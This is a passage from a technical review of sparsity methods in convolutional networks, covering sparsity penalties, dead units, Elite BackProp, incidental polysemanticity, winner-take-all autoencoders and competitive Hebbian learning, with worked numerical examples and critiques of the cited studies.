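If *a* is positive, the derivative is a − b + λ, which is zero at a = b − λ. This solution requires *b* to exceed λ. By symmetry, the negative solution is a = b + λ, which requires *b* to be below −λ. When *b* is between −λ and λ, the minimum is at zero. This rule, called soft thresholding, sets these small values to zero and moves all others towards zero by λ. A squared penalty, (λ/2)a², instead gives a = b / (1 + λ), which shrinks every nonzero value without setting any to zero.

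With λ = 0.5, a feature of strength 3 becomes 2.5 and loses 17 per cent. A feature of strength 0.6 becomes 0.1 and loses 83 per cent, and one of strength 0.4 disappears. The penalty shrinks a faint but real feature as much as noise of the same strength. The function log(1 + x²) shrinks strong features less, because its slope falls from 1 at x = 1 to 0.2 at x = 10. But its slope also vanishes near zero, so it makes small values smaller without setting them exactly to zero.

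A channel whose feature stays below the threshold on every image is a dead unit. With a ReLU, this can be permanent, because a channel that outputs zero on every image passes no gradient back to its weights.

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, measured how often this happens. They attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents to a convolutional image autoencoder and trained it on simple artificial images. Under an L1 penalty, 41.7 per cent of the latents died on dSprites, a set of black-and-white shapes, and 90.6 per cent on Shapes3D, a set of coloured scenes. When they instead kept only the 50 largest activations, 34.4 per cent died on dSprites and 62.7 per cent on Shapes3D. On Shapes3D, 86 latents were closely tied to a single property of the scene under L1, compared with 328 when they kept the 50 largest activations.

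The experiment does not establish Roy and colleagues' conclusion that the collapse is intrinsic to sparsification. They raised the L1 penalty a hundredfold during training, and a weaker final penalty might have left many latents active. Shapes3D images also vary in only six properties, and representing these should take far fewer than 8,192 latents.

### Other penalties

Several other penalties are meant to control which activations are zero. In the formulas below, *a* is an activation, *r* is a channel's average activation over many images, and ρ is a target for that average.

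| Penalty | Formula | Sparsity it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Σ abs(a_j) | Fewer and smaller activations overall, wherever they are cheapest to remove |
| KL divergence to a target rate | Σ [ρ log(ρ / r_j) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ) / (1 − r_j))] | Lifetime sparsity, with every channel in use |
| Entropy across channels | −Σ p_j log p_j, with p_j = exp(a_j) / Σ exp(a_i) | Population sparsity at each position |
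| L1/L2 ratio | Σ abs(a_j) / √(Σ a_j²) | Population sparsity if summed over channels, lifetime sparsity if summed over images |
| Group penalty | Σ over groups of √(Σ a_j² within the group) | Whole groups silent, with no sparsity inside an active group |

The KL penalty applies to activations between 0 and 1 and discourages both dead and overactive units. With a target of 0.05, the penalty is 0.49 for a channel that averages 0.5 and 0.15 for one that averages 0.001, and it grows without limit as the average approaches zero. However, the penalty depends only on the average, so a channel with an activation of 0.05 on every image meets the target exactly despite having no lifetime sparsity.

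Entropy is low when one channel dominates a position. *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Huesmann, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) converts this entropy into a perplexity, e^H, which ranges from 1 to the number of channels and can be read as the effective number of active channels. However, perplexity depends on the scale of the activations. Four channels with activations (0, 0, 0, 1) have a perplexity of 3.6, while (0, 0, 0, 10) has a perplexity of almost exactly 1, so training can lower the entropy by magnifying activations without deactivating any channel.

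Unlike an L1 penalty, the L1/L2 ratio does not favour weaker activity overall, because multiplying all activations by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. With two channels, the ratio is 1 for activations of (1, 0) or (5, 0) and about 1.41 for (1, 1), so minimising it favours activity in a single channel, as L1 does. The Hoyer measure rescales the ratio so that 0 means equal activity in all channels and 1 means a single active channel. Jacquier and colleagues add a ratio penalty to sparse autoencoders that already limit the number of active latents.

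A group penalty sums the Euclidean norms of groups of channels, which favors codes that use few groups. If channels 1 and 2 form one group and channels 3 and 4 another, the penalty is 5 for the code (3, 4, 0, 0) and 7 for (3, 0, 4, 0), although both have an L1 norm of 7. Rotating the activations within a group leaves the penalty unchanged, so it does not help separate the features in that group. If each group is one channel's feature map, the penalty turns off whole channels on an image but does not concentrate the activity of the remaining channels in a few positions.

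### Penalties inside a classifier

When training a classifier, researchers add the penalty to the classification loss instead of a reconstruction error. Much of this work aims to make networks faster. In *Accelerating Convolutional Neural Networks via Activation Map Compression*, Georgiadis (2019) sparsified the feature maps of classifiers because hardware can skip multiplications by zero. The ReLU already makes the last few layers very sparse, but often not the first few.

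*Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading* trains a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The network ends in one evidence map per grade. An L1 penalty on these maps makes the diagnosis easier to interpret by leaving activity only at the few places that support the grade, which a clinician can then inspect. Each map is tied to a grade in advance, so the penalty makes the maps spatially sparse but isn't needed to discover concepts.

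Huesmann and colleagues found reasons to avoid sparse activity. When they trained a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, sparsity jumped shortly before the test error began to rise. Penalizing sparsity by rewarding high perplexity prevented overfitting and raised accuracy. This penalty is lowest when all channels respond identically, so they had to keep it weak enough to avoid redundant filters. They did not measure whether it made the channels easier or harder to interpret.

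### Elite BackProp

Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*, designed a penalty for interpretability. During training, it keeps a running total of each channel's average activation on the images of each class. The *K* channels with the highest totals for a class form its elite, and they incur no penalty on images of that class. Any other channel adds the following amount to the loss, multiplied by a constant that sets the overall strength:

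```
activation × (channel's total for the class / K-th highest total for the class)
```

Suppose *K* is 2 and the channel totals for "highway" are 100, 80, 60 and 8. The first two channels are not penalized, the third has a penalty weight of 60/80 = 0.75, and the fourth has a weight of 8/80 = 0.1. The penalty weight is therefore largest for channels just below the top *K*. A channel can be in the top *K* for several classes, so one tree detector can serve both forest roads and streets.

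Kasioumis and colleagues applied the penalty to the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, with *K* = 25. They then fitted a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from which channels are active. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "channels A and C are active and B is not, so this is a highway". They compared Elite BackProp with ordinary training and with several other methods, including a penalty on deviations from a target activation rate:

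| Images and training | Network accuracy (%) | Hoyer sparsity | Tree agrees with network (%) | Channels in tree | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, ordinary | 87.5 | 0.56 | 82.4 | 44 | 56 |
| Roads, target rate | 88.9 | 0.93 | 84.4 | 19 | 36 |
| Roads, Elite BackProp | 89.5 | 0.93 | 89.9 | 12 | 36 |
| Animals, ordinary | 86.5 | 0.45 | 57.7 | 54 | 63 |
| Animals, target rate | 87.9 | 0.73 | 59.3 | 42 | 41 |
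| Animals, Elite BackProp | 89.2 | 0.86 | 72.7 | 26 | 32 |

On the road images, the target-rate penalty made activity as sparse as Elite BackProp did, but its tree needed more channels and agreed with the network less often. Assigning channels to classes therefore helped in ways that sparsity alone did not. Elite BackProp was not the most accurate method on the animals, where a winner-take-all layer reached 91.9 per cent and a variant of dropout reached 92.2 per cent. Both tasks were small, with three and six classes.

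The evidence that individual channels became more interpretable is thin. Kasioumis and colleagues show two selected examples. One channel responded to trees, roads and cyclists before the penalty and only to trees afterwards, and another stopped responding to trees but still responded to traffic signs. They measured accuracy, sparsity and the size of the rule set, but a short rule can still refer to a polysemantic channel. They ran no test with human observers.

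The trees also lose accuracy by reducing each activation to on or off. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* that, across seven datasets, rule models built on Elite BackProp averaged 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for the networks themselves. Their alternative assigns *K* channels to each class. On images of that class, it trains these channels towards 1 and all other channels towards 0. This raised the rules' average accuracy to 87 per cent and cut the size of the rule sets from 36 conditions to 17.

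This worked slightly better when Padalkar and colleagues assigned channels to classes at random than when they chose those that already responded most strongly to each class. Even with no ordinary classification loss, the rules were 79 per cent accurate. The new penalty is thus largely a classification loss applied to channels, and much of the specialisation it produces comes from the class labels. One channel assigned to bathrooms responded to both toilets and sinks, so it is a good detector of bathrooms but not of a single object. Padalkar and colleagues again measured interpretability by the size of the rules and showed heatmaps for a few channels.

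### How an L1 penalty can fuse features

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary 2023 report by Lecomte and colleagues, found that sparse regularisation can itself create polysemantic units. They studied an autoencoder with *n* features, at least as many hidden units, and an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Each input contains exactly one feature.

Every feature starts with small random weights to all the hidden units. Reconstruction strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all of them by the same constant amount, as in soft thresholding. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until each feature has only one unit left, usually the one to which its starting weight was largest.

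Two given features have a 1 in *m* chance of starting with their largest weights in the same unit, where *m* is the number of hidden units. If the two weights have the same sign, the decoder confuses the features, and training pushes at least one of them out of the unit. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative. A ReLU at the output then removes the false reading, so the loss gives no reason to separate them. About half of all collisions are of this kind:

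```
expected collisions        = n(n − 1) / 2m
expected polysemantic units ≈ n(n − 1) / 4m ≈ n² / 4m
```

With 100 features and 1,000 units, there are 4,950 pairs of features, so the expected numbers are about 5 collisions and 2.5 polysemantic units, even with ten units per feature. Reducing the expected number of polysemantic units to one would take about 2,500 units. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units agreed well with the estimate, which falls from about 64 polysemantic units to 4 over that range.

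Without the L1 penalty, the autoencoder would not be monosemantic. Lecomte and colleagues explain that every hidden unit would respond to every feature, because nothing would favour one set of axes over another. The penalty removes most of this mixing but leaves some pairs of features sharing a unit by accident.

The result also depends on the set-up, in which features never appear together. In a reply to the report, one reader predicted that the polysemantic units would mostly vanish if features sometimes coincided, since a shared unit would then cause errors. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that this assumption matters but argued that unrelated features seldom coincide in practice. The result is also limited because the hidden units can be negative, which lets a unit represent one feature with positive values and another with negative ones. A channel that ends in a ReLU cannot do this, so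 two features could share a channel in a convolutional network only if something else, such as surrounding context, distinguished them.

The published version, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, also observes the effect in trained models, as Shi and colleagues note.

If chance at the start of training causes the problem, a different initialization may help. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gave units a negative initial bias, which makes them harder to activate, and obtained more monosemantic units. These models performed better than the more polysemantic ones when there were more units than features, but worse when there were fewer. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a fused unit, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming ones and continuing training in the hope that each copy keeps one feature.

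### Sparse activations and sparse weights

Sparse weights limit how many connections a unit has, not how often it is active. In *Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), switching between L1 and squared penalties on the weights of two convolutional networks left the sparsity of their activations mostly unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and kept only about 1 weight in 1,000. The parts of the model needed for a simple task, such as closing a quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same training loss. Some, but not all, of the units in these parts had a single meaning across all the training data, and greater sparsity made the models less capable. Gao and colleagues also limited activations to 1 in 4, so weight sparsity may not be the only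 cause of these results. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) constrains activations instead. A language model described each unit and then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Its predictions were 87 per cent accurate for the sparse model and 67 per cent for a dense model of the same width, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

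## Winner-take-all over positions and over images

A sparsity penalty reduces the number of active channels by an amount that depends on the balance between the penalty and the rest of the loss. A winner-take-all rule fixes the number in advance by keeping the *k* largest activations in a group and setting the others to zero. It leaves the kept activations unchanged, so it avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. The clearest fully unsupervised example is the convolutional winner-take-all autoencoder of Makhzani and Frey, in which the activations of each channel compete first across the positions of an image and then across images.

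### The k-sparse autoencoder

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) uses a network without convolutions, so each hidden unit has a weight for every pixel. For each image, the network computes all the hidden activations and keeps the *k* largest. The decoder reconstructs the image from these activations, and only the units that produced them pass gradients back to their weights. This guarantees population sparsity, but it doesn't control how often each unit is active across images.

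Selecting the largest activations can pick the wrong units, because units with similar patterns interfere. Makhzani and Frey derived a condition that rules this out. Suppose an image is a sum of *k* patterns from the dictionary, which is the full set of learned patterns. Each pattern has length 1, the weights in the sum lie between z_min and z_max (both positive), and no two patterns in the dictionary have a cosine larger than μ in absolute value. Interference can then lower the activation for a pattern that is present to z_min − kμ z_max at worst. It can raise the activation for an absent pattern to kμ z_max at most. The selection is therefore correct if

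```
kμ ≤ z_min / (2 z_max)
```

For five equally strong patterns, this requires μ to be at most 0.1. If the weakest pattern is half as strong as the strongest, μ can be at most 0.05. So the guarantee holds only for nearly perpendicular patterns.

Small values of *k* also produced dead units. With *k* = 15 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a few units won early in training, each for a group of similar images. These units kept improving because they received gradients, while the others received none. Makhzani and Frey solved this by starting with *k* = 100 and lowering it to 15 over the first half of training.

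The value of *k* also changed what the units learned. With 1,000 units and *k* = 100, they learned small fragments of digits. At *k* = 40 they learned longer pen strokes, and at *k* = 10 they learned patterns so large that they no longer divided the digits into parts. A linear classifier trained on the features had an error of 1.54 per cent at *k* = 40, 1.35 per cent at *k* = 25 and 2.10 per cent at *k* = 10. The best other autoencoder in the comparison had an error of 1.60 per cent. An intermediate value also worked best on NORB, a set of photographs of toys.

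### Why convolutional autoencoders learn to copy

When Makhzani and Frey trained an autoencoder without convolutions on photographs of faces, it used different units for the same noses and mouths in different positions. Convolution removes this redundancy but makes it easy for the network to copy its input. If no pixel value is negative, a filter with a weight of 1 in the centre and 0 elsewhere copies the image into its feature map, and a decoder filter of the same form copies it back. The reconstruction is perfect, although the channel has not detected any features.

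Dropout, which deletes random activations during training, encourages this copying. If dropout deletes each activation with a probability of one half, a decoder that relies on one copy of a pixel has an expected squared error of at least 50 per cent of the pixel's squared value. With 16 copies, the best decoder weights reduce this to about 6 per cent. This is why dropout did not prevent the copying that Makhzani and Frey observed on house numbers.

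Keeping only one activation per feature map makes copying the input useless. Sixteen copy filters would all select the brightest pixel and leave the other 1,023 pixels of a 32-by-32 image blank. But if the decoder's filters are 11 by 11, one activation can add a patch of 121 pixels to the reconstruction, so training favours patches that resemble parts of the images.

### The two rules

The encoder is usually a stack of convolutional layers with small filters, each followed by a ReLU. The decoder is a single linear layer with larger filters. Training processes the images in mini-batches, and each mini-batch takes five steps:

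1. Compute the encoder's last feature maps for every image.
2. In each feature map, keep the largest activation and set the rest to zero. This is the spatial rule.
3. For each channel, compare these winners across the images, keep the top *k* per cent and set the rest to zero. This is the lifetime rule.
4. Rebuild each image from the activations that remain and measure the squared error.
5. Send gradients back only through those activations, and update the weights.

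Suppose the encoder has 128 channels and a mini-batch has 100 images of 28 by 28 pixels. The encoder produces 12,800 feature maps with about 10 million activations in total. The spatial rule leaves 12,800 winners, or 100 per channel. If *k* is 5 per cent, the lifetime rule leaves 5 per channel, or 640 in total. An image then has 6.4 active channels on average, but one image may have 20 and another none.

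Each channel keeps its five strongest winners even if they are far weaker than those of other channels. A smaller example, with two channels and five images, shows why this prevents dead units. The table gives the winners after the spatial rule:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 9 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Channel B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

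With *k* at 20 per cent, the lifetime rule keeps the 9 in channel A and the 0.4 in channel B, so both channels receive gradients. A rule that kept only the larger value for each image would keep channel A's every time, and channel B would never learn. This is why the lifetime rule needs no gradual schedule. Makhzani and Frey also preferred it to a KL penalty because it reaches any target rate without a penalty strength to tune.

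The exception is a channel whose winners are all zeros. It learns nothing from the mini-batch because, as a reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2015, pointed out, a channel has to be active to be updated. The reviewer suggested measuring how many filters were inactive during training, but the published paper gives no such figure.

Another reviewer asked why the spatial rule keeps only one activation. Makhzani and Frey replied that keeping more had reduced the reconstruction error but increased the classification error, because it prevented the model from learning "sharp filters".

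After training, they switch both rules off and summarise each small region of a feature map by its largest value. They found that this less sparse description gave better classification. An image's description also no longer depends on the other images in its mini-batch. But a channel can now be active at more than one position and for more than 5 per cent of images, so anyone inspecting the trained network sees denser activity than the rules allowed during training.

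### From fragments to whole shapes

The lifetime rate affects the filters much as *k* does in the k-sparse autoencoder. Makhzani and Frey trained 64 channels on MNIST at several rates. With the spatial rule alone, every channel had to contribute to every image, and the filters became local fragments. At a lifetime rate of 20 per cent, they became rarer patterns that were more useful for classification. At 5 per cent, the patterns were so rare and varied that they no longer divided the digits into parts.

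Much of this probably follows from the number of patches allowed per image. The spatial rule alone allows 64, adding a rate of 20 per cent reduces that to 12.8 on average, and a rate of 5 per cent reduces it to 3.2. Small fragments are enough to reconstruct a digit from 64 patches, but with only about three, each must cover a large part of it. The same reasoning may explain why 5 per cent worked well on MNIST for an autoencoder without convolutions, which had 1,000 units and therefore about 50 active per image. A suitable rate therefore depends on the number of channels.

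The right sparsity rate also depends on the images. With 64 channels, a rate of 10 per cent was too sparse for photographs of faces, but on patches of ImageNet photographs it produced varied detectors for corners, circles and blobs.

Makhzani and Frey judged the sparsity rates by classification performance and by whether the filters looked like parts. Someone who wants channels that are easy to name might choose a different rate, since a filter shaped like a whole 7 is easier to name than one shaped like a short curve.

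### Results on three datasets

Makhzani and Frey tested the features by training a linear classifier on them while keeping the filters fixed. The table gives the classifier's accuracy when it was trained with all the training labels on features from their best stacked version, in which each autoencoder learns from the output of the one below.

| Dataset | Winner-take-all (%) | Best other features learned without labels (%) | Network trained with labels (%) |
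|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52 | 99.61 (convolutional kernel network) | 99.47 |
| House numbers | 93.1 | 90.6 (k-means clustering of patches) | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1 | 82.9 (a sparse coding method, averaged over seven models) | 88.3 |

The features were most useful when labels were scarce. With 300 labelled digits, they gave an error of 3.47 per cent, compared with 7.18 per cent for a convolutional network trained on the same labels. With 10,000 labels, the convolutional network was slightly better. With 1,000 labelled house numbers, the features gave an accuracy of 76.2 per cent, compared with 63.9 per cent for a variational autoencoder without convolutions.

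These figures are now of historical interest, because *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a linear classifier on features also learned without labels.

It is also unclear how much the sparsity rules contributed. On CIFAR-10, a single winner-take-all layer with 64 channels reached 68.9 per cent accuracy, against 62.3 per cent for k-means with as many channels. Makhzani and Frey attribute the difference to convolution, because k-means on separate patches learns shifted copies of the same pattern. Their tables do not compare convolutional autoencoders with and without the lifetime rule.

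These results don't measure interpretability, because a linear classifier could do equally well on rotated channels. The only other evidence is a set of pictures, mostly of decoder filters.

These pictures are some evidence that each first-layer channel represents a single visual pattern. A channel adds the same patch to the reconstruction each time it fires, varying only in strength, so using it for two things that look different would increase the error. An ordinary classifier doesn't have this constraint. But a decoder filter only shows what a channel adds to the reconstruction. What activates the channel depends on the encoder, which has its own weights. Makhzani and Frey found that forcing the convolutional encoder and decoder to share weights made the features generalise worse. The pictures also provide little information about the upper layers, on which the best accuracies depend.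 For these, the paper shows only some second-layer feature maps for one digit.

### What the rules assume

The spatial rule assumes that each pattern occurs at most once per image. This is reasonable for a single centred digit, but not for the house number 77 or a car with two visible wheels. A wheel-detecting channel can reconstruct only one of the wheels, so the other needs a second channel or is left out of the reconstruction. Textures such as grass or brick fit the assumption even less well, because they consist of repeated patterns.

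Later versions relax the rule. *Exploiting Spatio-Temporal Structure with Recurrent Winner-Take-All Networks* (2016) extends the method to video and applies the rule only to the decoder's input, while the full feature maps carry information to the next frame. *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (2019) drops the spatial rule and makes channels compete at each position, so a pattern can recur. It also uses a lifetime rule, and its filters learned straight and curved edges from handwritten characters.

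Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, kept only the strongest 20 per cent of positions in each channel of one layer of a classifier. On ten ImageNet classes, this raised accuracy from 87.8 to 89.4 per cent on the original test images, and from 49.3 to 55.4 per cent when the images' textures were replaced with unrelated ones. In a separate test on another network, images synthesised to match only the strong activations preserved the structure of a scene, while those matched to the weak ones preserved mainly local texture. Spatial sparsity may therefore favour channels for shapes over channels for textures. This would not necessarily make individual channels easier to interpret, since people can name both shapes and textures, and Li and colleagues did not measure interpretability.

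The lifetime rule assumes that each mini-batch represents the whole dataset and that every channel should be active equally often. Both assumptions cause problems for rare concepts. Cauliflowers make up about one in 1,000 ImageNet images, so about 90 per cent of random mini-batches of 100 images contain none. A channel that detects cauliflowers must still keep its five strongest activations in those mini-batches. Unless these are zero, their gradients pull the filter towards something other than cauliflowers.

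Common concepts have the opposite problem. If a stroke appears in 40 of 100 images and the rate is 5 per cent, one channel can represent it in only five of them. Covering all 40 takes at least eight channels, which may be near-duplicates or each specialise in a variant of the stroke.

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the assumption of equal rates on a language model. Each latent in the sparse autoencoder kept only its strongest activations in a mini-batch, as in the lifetime rule. No latents died, but giving every latent the same quota worked poorly. Unequal quotas, with a few latents active often and most rarely, preserved over 10 per cent more of the language model's performance when the reconstructions replaced its activations. Ayonrinde notes that mini-batches must be large enough that each latent can be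 expected to activate every few mini-batches. The experiments used only text, and Ayonrinde leaves open whether the results carry over to images.

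## Competition between channels

In the convolutional winner-take-all autoencoder, activations compete only within their own channel, first across positions and then across images. Channels affect each other only through the reconstruction they share, so two of them can learn almost the same pattern. Other methods make channels compete for the same patch of an image. The channel that responds most strongly suppresses the others and learns that patch, while the others gradually learn patches that it represents badly. This should make the channels differ from one another, but it does not guarantee that each represents a single concept.

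### One update in numbers

In *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), Rumelhart and Zipser presented an early form of this competition, called competitive learning, as a way to discover features. For each input, only the unit with the strongest response learns. Its weights move a fraction of the way towards the input, so each unit's weights gradually settle near the middle of a cluster of similar inputs. A unit whose starting weights are far from every input may never win and so never learn. One remedy is to handicap units that win often.

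Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, also push the runner-up away from the input. Their rule is Hebbian, which means that a weight changes according to the activity at its two ends and needs no error signal from later layers. In its simplest version, the rule is

```
change in w = η g (x − (w·x) w)
```

Here x is the input, w is the unit's list of weights, w·x is its response and η is the learning rate. The unit with the strongest response has g = 1, so its weights move towards the input. The unit with the second-strongest response has g = −Δ, a small negative number, so its weights move away. All other units have g = 0. The term (w·x)w keeps the length of w close to 1.

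Suppose an input has only two pixels, η is 0.5 and Δ is 0.4. The table shows what happens when the input (1, 0), in which only the first pixel is bright, appears twice in a row:

| | Weights at the start | Response | g | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 1 | (1.00, 0.15) | (1.00, 0.07) |
| Channel B | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | −0.4 | (0.73, 0.70) | (0.63, 0.80) |

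For channel B, the bracket in the first update is (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48). Multiplying by 0.5 × −0.4 gives a change of about (−0.07, 0.10). Both channels start with a larger weight on the first pixel, but after two updates B has a larger weight on the second. Under plain competitive learning, B's weights would have stayed the same until it won an input.

In the original form of the algorithm, the units inhibit one another until only a few remain active, which requires solving differential equations for every input. Krotov and Hopfield found that ranking the units by their first responses works well and is much faster.

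They tested this version with 2,000 hidden units and no convolutions, then trained a classifier on the units' outputs. On MNIST, the error was 1.52 per cent, about the same as for a network of the same size trained entirely with labels. On CIFAR-10, it was 49.25 per cent, compared with 44.74 per cent for the network trained with labels.

Krotov and Hopfield also show the weights of 20 randomly chosen units from the MNIST network. One detects a slanted line and another a corner, but one responds to both 4s and 5s, and another to both 2s and 4s. Each of these last two may detect a stroke that its two digits share, so neither is necessarily polysemantic. Competition made the units differ without making each one respond to only one digit.

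The weights also include large negative values, which mark places where the digit should have no ink. This can make pictures of the weights hard to read, because they show both what a unit's inputs have in common and what distinguishes them from similar inputs. In *Prototype-based interpretation of the functionality of neurons in winner-take-all neural networks*, Zarei Sabzevar, Ghiasi-Shirazi and Harati (2020) studied a related effect in classifiers that output the label of the winning unit. They split each unit's weights into a positive prototype, built from the inputs it should win, and a negative one, built from inputs of other classes that it won by mistake. The two prototypes looked almost identical, because the inputs a unit wins by mistake resemble those it should win.

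### Soft competition in deep convolutional networks

*SoftHebb* (2021) replaces the single winner with a softmax, which turns the responses in a layer into positive shares that add up to 1. If u is a unit's response and τ is a temperature that controls how evenly the shares spread, the unit's share and the change in its weights are

```
y_k = exp(u_k / τ) / Σ exp(u_l / τ)
change in w_k = η y_k (x − u_k w_k)
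```

This is the previous rule with the share *y* in place of *g*. For the example's starting responses of 0.96 and 0.80, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 0.54 and 0.46, while a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.83 and 0.17. *SoftHebb* interprets each share as the probability that a particular hidden cause produced the input.

In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) applied the rule to convolutional networks, where the channels compete to respond to each patch. They reversed the sign of the update for every channel except the one with the strongest response. They trained the layers one at a time on unlabelled images, keeping each layer fixed while training the next.

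The choice between hard and soft competition had a large effect on classification accuracy. With one convolutional layer on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier reached 71.1 per cent accuracy on features from soft competition and 62.7 per cent on those from hard competition. Untrained random filters gave 63.9 per cent, and the same network trained with labels reached 72.4 per cent.

Hard competition produced simple edge filters in deeper layers as well as in the first. People can easily describe edge filters, so the network with hard competition may have had more readable channels despite its lower accuracy, though Journé and colleagues did not test this.

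Earlier competitive networks had gained little from extra layers, but networks with soft competition improved with depth. With three convolutional layers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 80.3 per cent, compared with 84.0 per cent for training with labels. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, four layers reached 76.2 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent for the network trained with labels. On ImageNet, five layers reached 27.3 per cent, about twice the 14.0 per cent from random filters but far below the 76.5 per cent that Journé and colleagues quote for a larger self-supervised network.

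Journé and colleagues show the patches that most strongly activate five randomly chosen channels in each of the first and fourth layers of the STL-10 network. The first-layer channels respond to small, simple patterns on all kinds of objects, while the fourth-layer channels respond to larger patterns on particular types of object. The number of channels quadruples with each layer, reaching 6,144 in the fourth, so five channels are a very small sample of that layer.

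### Inhibition in proportion to overlap

A rule with one winner suppresses every other unit, including those that represent something else in the same patch. The locally competitive algorithm, developed by Rozell and colleagues, finds a sparse code for an image from a fixed dictionary of patterns, usually called atoms. It avoids this problem by making two units inhibit each other only as much as their atoms overlap.

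Each unit has an internal state *u*, which changes over time, and an activation *a*, which is zero unless the state exceeds a threshold λ. Above the threshold, *a* equals u − λ. With φ for an atom of length 1 and *x* for the image, the state changes at the rate

```
du_i/dt = −u_i + φ_i·x − Σ (φ_i·φ_j) a_j     (sum over all j other than i)
```

The first term makes the state decay. The second raises it in proportion to how well the atom matches the image. The third lowers it by each other unit's activation, multiplied by the overlap between the two units' atoms. *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits* describes how such thresholds create the competition that makes the code sparse. With the threshold rule above, the activations settle at the minimum of the L1 objective for that image.

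Suppose a dictionary contains an edge, a near-copy of it with an overlap of 0.8, and a colour blob that overlaps with neither. The image contains the edge at strength 1 and the blob at strength 0.6, and λ is 0.1:

| Atom | Match with the image | State after settling | Final activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Near-copy of the edge | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08 | 0 |
| Colour blob | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

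The near-copy becomes active at first, but the edge then pushes its state below the threshold. The blob stays active because nothing inhibits it. Keeping only the two best matches would have retained the edge and its near-copy and missed the blob. The k-sparse autoencoder of Makhzani and Frey can make this kind of error when its patterns overlap. The locally competitive algorithm avoids it but has to settle again for every image, while an ordinary convolutional layer needs only one pass.

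In *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, Kim, Onweller and colleagues used this algorithm to learn 128 atoms from 1,000 charts, such as line and bar graphs. Each atom covers 16 by 16 pixels and applies at many positions, as in a convolutional layer. They compared the atoms with the filters of a convolutional autoencoder of the same size. The autoencoder learned no recognisable patterns when trained normally, but it learned edges and line segments when they trained it to remove noise added to its input.

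Filters that looked alike in the two models behaved differently. Kim and colleagues took a red diagonal line filter and a blue one from each model and mapped how each responded across a chart. The two autoencoder filters had nearly identical maps and responded to almost any fine detail. The corresponding atoms in the other model responded only where the chart matched them. For one patch, 5 of the 128 atoms and all 128 autoencoder filters were active. Over the whole dataset, the average cross-correlation between activation maps was 29.5 for the atoms and 420.8 for the filters.

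This supports the claim that competition makes similar-looking channels respond to different things, but the sparse code's threshold may also have contributed. The threshold produces exact zeros, and maps that are mostly zero tend to have a low cross-correlation whatever their peaks represent. An autoencoder with a threshold and no competition would have been a better comparison. Kim and colleagues also judged by eye which atoms corresponded to meaningful categories, which is relatively easy with charts because they consist largely of coloured lines, bars and text.

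### Blocks with a single winner

In *Compete to Compute* (2013), Srivastava, Masci and colleagues added competition between units to networks trained with gradients from a loss. They divided each layer into small blocks, mostly of two units, and passed on only the largest response in each block. The other units output zero and so receive no gradient for that input, which means each unit learns only from inputs for which its response is the largest in its block.

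Srivastava and colleagues report that these networks tended to outperform networks with ordinary activation functions and to forget less when the training data changed. A NIPS reviewer thought the forgetting experiment was "not quite correct".

A ReLU compares each response with zero, while a block compares its channels' responses with one another and keeps only the largest. If two channels have responses of 3 and 1, ReLUs keep both, but a block keeps only the 3. If the responses are −1 and −4, ReLUs set both to zero, but a block keeps the −1. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues note in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014) that ReLUs and blocks both leave only part of the network active for any input. With blocks, the size of that part is fixed. Every block has a winner even when none of its channels represents the patch, so an active channel may match the patch poorly.

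In a stochastic version, a larger response makes a unit more likely to win but does not guarantee it. Panousis and Chatzis (2023), in *DISCOVER*, use this version to make image classifiers easier to interpret. For each block, the network takes three steps:

1. Apply a softmax to the responses, which gives each unit a probability of winning.
2. Draw the winner at random with these probabilities.
3. Pass on the winner's response and set the others to zero.

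In a block of two units with responses of 3 and 1, the stronger unit wins 88 per cent of the time. In a block of 16 where one unit has a response of 3 and the rest have 1, the strongest wins only 33 per cent of the time, so larger blocks need larger differences to produce a predictable winner. Panousis and Chatzis draw winners at random even after training, so the set of active units for an image can change from one run to the next. They average the classifier's output over four draws.

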